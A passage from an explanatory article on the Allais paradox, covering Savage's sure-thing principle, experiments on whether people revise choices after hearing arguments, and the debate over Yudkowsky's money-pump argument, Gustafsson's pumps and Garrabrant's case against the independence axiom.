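Every option has the same probabilities as before, but C and D now pay the same only on tickets 12–90. Crossing those tickets out no longer turns the second choice into the first, so the sure-thing principle alone does not rule out choosing A and D. Savage's table supports that principle more directly than it supports independence, which applies to probabilities regardless of which tickets win which prizes.

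Savage can close the gap by adding the premise that if two options give the same prizes with the same probabilities, it should not matter which tickets win. The two versions of D are then equally good, and someone who prefers C to the first must prefer C to the second. Some theories reject this premise, including regret theory, in which people care what the other option would have paid on the same ticket. But it would be awkward for Allais to reject it, because he described his lotteries purely by their prizes and probabilities. Hagen showed that the reply needs an extra premise, but this is not a reason to choose D, and Allais still has to rely on certainty or complementarity to provide one.

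### How Savage changed his mind

Dietrich and colleagues ask how Savage's reasoning could have removed his preference for D. They use the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning, in which a person starts with some attitudes and forms a new one that seems to follow from them. Savage started with an intuitive preference for D over C. The table then led him to prefer C assuming that one of tickets 1–11 came up, and to be indifferent assuming that any other ticket did. From these two attitudes he concluded that he would rather have C overall.

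Savage now had two contradictory preferences. On Broome's account, reasoning can add an attitude but not remove one, so the preference for D must have faded by itself. Savage described something similar elsewhere in the book. When he noticed that his preferences were circular, he found that he no longer held at least one of them.

These steps do not determine which preference should fade, and someone else could follow them and keep the preference for D. Dietrich and colleagues looked for an ordinary mistake behind Savage's original choice of D and found none. He knew all the prizes and probabilities, made no slip in his reasoning and showed no lack of self-control. In their view, he kept the preference for C because he approved of thinking in terms of tickets, which is also how his theory represents choices. Savage could coherently call his first choice an error by his own standards, but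 this does not entitle economists to call the same choice an error when other people make it.

### Choices after hearing the arguments

Experiments can investigate whether other people share Savage's standards. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed that a way of choosing is rational for a person if they do not want to change it after seeing it analysed. This is close to Allais's view, though someone who fails to understand the analysis could also meet the criterion.

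In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave 38 business people a version of the paradox based on an urn of 100 balls, so Savage's reasoning applied to it directly. About 40% violated expected utility at first. They then read two prepared answers, one arguing for each side, and discussed their choices with MacCrimmon in an interview. During the interviews people moved towards expected utility. However, an interviewer who means only to explain an argument may persuade people to accept it.

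In 1974, Tversky and another psychologist, Paul Slovic, therefore replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Of their 29 participants, those who had chosen the Allais pattern read Savage's argument before choosing again, and the rest read Allais's. Mongin reports that 17 participants (59%) chose the Allais pattern in the second round. Dietrich and colleagues give 59% for the first round. Both can be right if equal numbers switched in each direction. Most people in both groups kept their original choices. In a second experiment, other participants rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their choices clearly favoured expected utility. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results.

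A later repeat of the first experiment at the University of Osnabrück had 147 participants and paid them according to one of their choices. Before reading an argument, 60 participants violated the sure-thing principle, split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse. Afterwards, almost the same number violated it (61), but 50 of them showed the Allais pattern and only 11 the reverse.

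Of the 87 people who read Allais's argument, 31 (36%) switched to the Allais pattern, and of the 60 who read Savage's, 32 (53%) switched to consistent choices. Half of those 32 had started with the reverse pattern, which neither Allais nor Savage defended. But ignorance of the principle cannot explain why the other 28 still violated it after reading Savage's argument.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more support for Savage in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% selected the sure-thing principle. Three quarters of them then broke it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict, 34% of the rule-breakers changed their choices, 16% gave up the rule, and about half did neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that violations are mainly mistakes.

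The two designs measure different things. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented the principle as a general rule, without applying it to a particular problem or arguing against it. In Osnabrück, people saw what the principle implied for choices they had just made. The principle may be easier to accept in the abstract than when it means giving up D. Savage would probably not have considered either result decisive, since he thought the principle was like a rule of logic, whose validity does not depend on how many people follow it.

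### Three tests that disagree

Economists have also looked for signs of error without arguing with the participants. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but a perfect ability to work out the best option, would choose differently. They studied the common-ratio effect, so their results bear only indirectly on the choice that Savage reversed.

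In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30, or between versions with both probabilities divided by five. Each method gave a different verdict:

- **Understanding:** Participants wrote down the probabilities and prizes of each option. When they did so correctly, they chose the safer option 15 percentage points more often in the original problem than in the scaled-down one. When they made errors, the gap was only 8 points. Misunderstanding the options therefore does not explain the effect.
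- **Confidence:** Participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The gap was 19 points for ratings of 50 or more, but it reversed to 15 points in the other direction for lower ratings. If low confidence indicates a mistake, then people make mistakes when they *fail* to show the effect.
- **Matching errors:** Participants also faced riskless versions in which every ticket for an option paid the same amount, which they had to calculate. One option was always objectively better, yet their errors produced a gap of 14 points, close to the 17 points in the risky versions. This suggests that the effect itself is a mistake.

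Bernheim and colleagues found problems with all three methods. The first missed about a quarter of the objectively wrong answers in the riskless tasks. In a follow-up experiment on confidence, when people doubted a risky choice, their main reasons suggested a poorly made decision in only 22% of cases. In half of the cases, a main reason was that the chosen option was risky. The third method had mostly detected confusion, because many participants mistook the riskless tasks for gambles. When the instructions stressed that there was no risk, or when people had described the options correctly, the pattern largely disappeared from the riskless tasks but remained in the risky ones.

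## Yudkowsky's money-pump argument and the replies to it

Another way to show that a pattern of choice is a mistake is to find a situation in which it costs the person money whatever happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI safety, tried this in three blog posts in January 2008. In the first, *The Allais Paradox* (19 January), he offered a choice between A and B:

- **A:** $24,000 for certain
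- **B:** $27,000 with probability 33/34, otherwise nothing

and then between C and D:

- **C:** $24,000 with probability 34%, otherwise nothing
- **D:** $27,000 with probability 33%, otherwise nothing

The average payouts are $24,000 for A, about $26,206 for B, $8,160 for C and $8,910 for D, so the riskier option pays about 9% more on average in both choices. Despite the post's title, this is a common-ratio problem, not Allais's best-known one. The second choice multiplies both winning probabilities by 0.34, so choosing A and D violates expected utility for the reason given in the first section.

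### The die and the switch

Yudkowsky turned the second choice into a game with two stages. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die, and any number above 34 ends the game without a prize. Otherwise, a switch determines the prize at 12:05. If the switch is on "safe", the player gets $24,000. If it is on "risky", he rolls a 34-sided die and the player gets $27,000 unless it shows 34. Before noon, the two settings are equivalent to C and D, but once the first die has come up 34 or lower, they are equivalent to A and B.

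The switch starts on "safe". A player with the Allais pattern prefers D to C, so they pay one cent to move it to "risky". Suppose the die then shows 12. The player now faces A and B, prefers A, and pays another cent to move the switch back. Yudkowsky described only this case, but the player also loses if the game ends at noon:

| First roll | Player who pays to move the switch | Player who leaves it alone |
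|---|---|---|
| 1–34 | $24,000 minus two cents | $24,000 |
| 35–100 | Minus one cent | Nothing |

One commenter pointed out that a player who ends up with $23,999.98 has little to complain about, but leaving the switch alone would have given the same prize for free. Others objected that a real money pump would run repeatedly, and that people who played many times would go by the average payout. However, the loss occurs in a single game, and a player can avoid it by choosing A and C, which does not require going by averages. The charge could also be more than one cent, since a player with stronger preferences could be charged more for each move of the switch.

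The argument relies on four premises about the player:

1. Before noon, they value the two-stage game exactly as they value C and D.
2. They act on each preference as it arises and will pay at least a cent to do so.
3. Before noon, they do not consider what they will do at 12:05.
4. At 12:05, they ignore the 66% chance of nothing that has now passed, and choose as if someone had just offered them A or B.

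People often violate the first premise, the reduction of compound lotteries. In Conlisk's common-consequence experiment, the Allais pattern became much rarer when students saw the gambles in steps. Many people who choose A and D when each gamble is shown in a single step might therefore never pay the first cent.

### The value of certainty

Many readers replied that certainty is valuable in itself. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Zut Allais!* (20 January), answered that "one time's certainty is another time's probability". The $24,000 is uncertain before noon and becomes certain if the first die comes up 34 or lower. A player who gives extra value to certainty therefore reverses their preference halfway through the game.

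One reader added a term for certainty to the expected-utility formula, and Yudkowsky objected that utilities belong to outcomes, not probabilities. This is true within expected-utility theory, but someone who gives certainty extra weight may be following a different theory, such as rank-dependent utility. The objection shows only that such a person is not maximising expected utility, which nobody disputed, so the case against them depends on the money pump.

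He also cited evidence that people defend inconsistent preferences even when they can see the cost. His example, which he gave from memory, used two bets:

- a one-third chance of winning $18, otherwise losing $1.50
- a 95% chance of winning $4, otherwise losing $0.25

Most people would rather play the second bet but put a higher price on the first. A trader can sell them the first bet at that higher price, swap it for the second, buy the second back at the lower price they put on it, and start again. Researchers demonstrated this to a gambler in Las Vegas, who valued one bet at 550 points, swapped it for another and sold the new bet for 401. The gambler saw the loss of 149 points and admitted to poor reasoning, but had "no qualms".

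The gambler's case is a good reason not to treat people's willingness to defend choosing A and D as proof that the pattern is sensible. It is not direct evidence about independence, because the gambler was inconsistent between choosing bets and pricing them. The trader in that case can also repeat the cycle immediately, whereas Yudkowsky's money pump needs a new game each time.

Yudkowsky accepted that people may pay for a feeling of certainty if that is what they want. He asked whether they would still do so if the prize were 24,000 lives and one person died each time they moved the switch.

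Yudkowsky (2008), in *Allais Malaise* (21 January), replied to some readers who thought he was calling the choice of A irrational. He explained that neither A nor D is irrational by itself, but choosing both is. In his examples, someone who needs $24,000 for a lifesaving operation should choose A and C, and someone with a million dollars in the bank should choose B and D. By the test he had given the day before, A and C are better if the first $24,000 matters more than 33 times as much as the next $3,000, and B and D are better if it matters less than that.

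To apply the test, he suggested measuring utility by the logarithm of total wealth, and advised anyone whose wealth would double with the $24,000 to take A. That example is wrong, because on a logarithmic scale such a person should take B. A is better only for someone with less than about $550. The error does not affect the main argument, since the same test applies to both choices.

### Distrust, regret and planning

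Several of the better objections imply that people who choose A and D are answering a different problem from the one stated. The simplest is that they distrust the gambles, since it is easier to cheat someone with dice than with a promise of $24,000. Suppose a player who cares only about the average payout thinks that any gamble has a 10% chance of being rigged so that it never pays. B is then worth about $23,585, which is less than A's $24,000, but D is still worth more than C ($8,019 against $7,344). This player chooses A and D without violating any axiom, because they are acting on different probabilities from the stated ones.

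Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that changing the problem can justify any answer. Such distrust also cannot explain why Kahneman and Tversky found violations when both options were gambles, since it would reduce every chance of winning by the same proportion.

Another reply is that regret is part of the outcome. Someone who takes B and loses knows that they gave up a sure $24,000, while someone who takes D and loses can tell themselves that they would probably have lost anyway. If getting nothing after refusing a sure $24,000 is worse than just getting nothing, then A and D can both maximise expected utility. But for someone whose utility is otherwise linear in money, the regret would have to be as bad as losing more than $75,000 to make A better than B.

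A player who feels such regret can also escape the pump. As a commenter noted, the possibility of regret returns at 12:05, when the player knows they can take the $24,000 for certain, so they want the switch on "safe" from the start. But this defence reconciles the pattern with the independence axiom only by redescribing the outcomes to include regret. The axiom itself is unchanged and now applies to a longer list of outcomes.

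*On The Independence Axiom*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that if any feeling can count as part of an outcome, no behaviour could ever violate the axiom. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of expected utility, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as different only if a rational person may prefer one to the other. This rules out arbitrary redescriptions, but people can still disagree about which preferences are rational.

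A reader of the LessWrong essay suggested testing whether regret causes the pattern by giving the prize to a charity, so that the person choosing never learns the result. If people still chose A and D, disappointment at losing could not be the explanation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who had defended the disappointment explanation in the same discussion, knew of no such study.

In a comment on his third post, Yudkowsky offered what he considered the strongest argument for the pattern. Someone who is certain to receive $24,000 in five years can borrow $18,000 against it today, which they could not safely do with a 34% chance of the same sum. Certainty then has a practical benefit that does not depend on anyone's feelings. This too changes the outcomes, because the person gets the use of a loan as well as the prize. The argument also requires a long wait for the money, so it does not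 apply to a player who will be paid at 12:05.

### Samuelson and Allais on reasoning in stages

If a player trusts the dice and cares only about the prizes, the main dispute is over the fourth premise, that past risks no longer matter. Samuelson relied on the same idea at the Paris conference in 1952. He argued, as in the coin-toss example, that someone who prefers lottery P to lottery Q should ignore a third lottery R that may come up whichever of the two they choose.

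According to Mongin, Allais was the only participant to stress that this argument turns a single choice into a problem with stages. Allais objected that Samuelson inferred what a person should prefer before the draw from what they would prefer after it. Before the draw, R can still complement P or Q. In his 1953 article, Allais wrote that reasoning after the draw "eliminates an essential component".

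This explains how someone could prefer D before noon and A at 12:05, but not how they should set the switch. A player who adopts each point of view in turn pays twice. Yudkowsky's argument goes further than Samuelson's because it shows that changing views costs the player money.

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed more exactly what the argument from stages requires. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, his result is that independence follows if people carry out the plans they make and, at each stage, choose only on the basis of what is still possible. Someone who rejects independence can therefore keep the first condition and give up the second.

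### Three ways out of the pump

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina defended that option. In his view, a risk that a person has faced without being harmed is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant. At 12:05, the player has already borne a 66% risk of getting nothing. They still judge the choice as part of the original gamble, in which they preferred D to C, so they leave the switch on "risky". They have paid one cent for D, which they could not have had for free, and have not suffered a sure loss.

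A drawback of this view is that two people with the same wealth, tastes and options may have to choose differently at 12:05 only because one of them survived an earlier risk. A person would also need a way to decide which of their many past risks still count.

A player could instead make a plan and keep to it, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. This player also pays one cent for D and leaves the switch on "risky", even if A now looks better. Thornley summarised Gustafsson's objection as a dilemma. If the player still prefers A at 12:05, they are acting against their own preference. If they have come to prefer B, they have changed their preferences, which does not defend the original ones. *On The Independence Axiom* answers that the player preferred the plan as a whole all along. This avoids the dilemma, but it makes the player's attitude to A and B depend on past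 risks, as in Machina's view.

The third reply appeals to foresight. A commenter on the first post asked why anyone would pay to move the switch before noon if they knew they would later pay to move it back. Players who know the rules and think ahead refuse the first payment and keep C for free, so the pump fails against them. In *Zut Allais!* Yudkowsky asked readers whether, knowing what was coming, they would still pay twice or would "prefer to reconsider", but a player with foresight can decline to pay without reconsidering either preference.

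### A pump that works against foresight

Gustafsson accepts that a money pump is convincing only if the victim knows the whole set-up in advance. He shows how to exploit foresight with someone whose preferences run in a circle: X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. This person owns X and will receive up to three offers:

1. They can pay a small amount to keep X and end the trading.
2. If they refuse, they can swap X for Y and end the trading.
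3. If they refuse again, they can swap X for Z.

They know they would accept Z at the last stage, so at the second stage they would take Y, which they prefer to Z. At the first stage they compare Y with X minus a small payment, and they pay. If they had turned down every offer, they would have kept X without paying.

The same idea works against the Allais pattern with a small change to Yudkowsky's game. The switch starts on "risky", and the player can move it to "safe" for free at 12:05. Before noon, they can pay one cent to lock it on "risky". A player with foresight wants D but knows that at 12:05 they would move the switch and end up with C, so they pay for the lock and get D minus one cent. Whatever the dice show, they end up a cent poorer than if they had left the switch alone and not bought the lock.

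| Player | Yudkowsky's game | Game with a lock |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on each preference without looking ahead | Pays one or two cents and gets C | Gets C for free |
| Looks ahead | Gets C for free | Pays one cent and gets D |
| Counts past risks or keeps to a plan | Pays one cent and gets D | Gets D for free |

The first player suffers a sure loss in Yudkowsky's game, and the second suffers one in the game with a lock. It may seem unfair to blame the second player, who cannot control what they will want at 12:05 and chooses as well as they can given that. Gustafsson answers a similar objection to his own pump by agreeing that the payment is reasonable given the person's preferences, but he blames the preferences that make it necessary.

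The third player avoids a sure loss in both games. The case against this player depends on the principle that only the parts of a problem a person can still reach should affect what it is rational to choose. Gustafsson calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability, and it is a general form of the fourth premise. Someone who accepts it has a strong reason to reject the Allais pattern, but the pumps give no reason to accept it.

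### Garrabrant's case against the axiom

In 2022 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant attacked this premise on LessWrong. In a comment that *On The Independence Axiom* reproduces, he wrote that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake". He said every argument he knew for it assumes that people stop caring about possibilities once they learn those possibilities did not happen. Garrabrant prefers "updateless" agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything.

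His main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, whom he treats as a single agent. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which would suit him much better than either city, and they will move there if he gets it. Since this plan already favours Bob, they agree on Atlanta if the job falls through. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference, which violates independence. Yet nobody can pump money out of them. If Bob does not get the job, they will not pay to switch to Boston, because they still take into account the good chance he had of getting it.

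Some readers answered that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, leaving both better off than under the original plan. Garrabrant replied that he was assuming they had no efficient way to do this. Another reader proposed treating "Atlanta, after Bob missed out on the job" as a separate outcome, which again preserves independence by redescribing the outcomes.

The example is persuasive because it involves two people. Alice accepted a plan that favoured Bob in return for getting her way if the job fell through, so fairness gives them a reason to care about what might have happened. A single player choosing between $24,000 and $27,000 has no such agreement to honour. Garrabrant thinks one person can make similar bargains between their own competing preferences, but he would still need to identify which preferences compete in a choice between sums of money.
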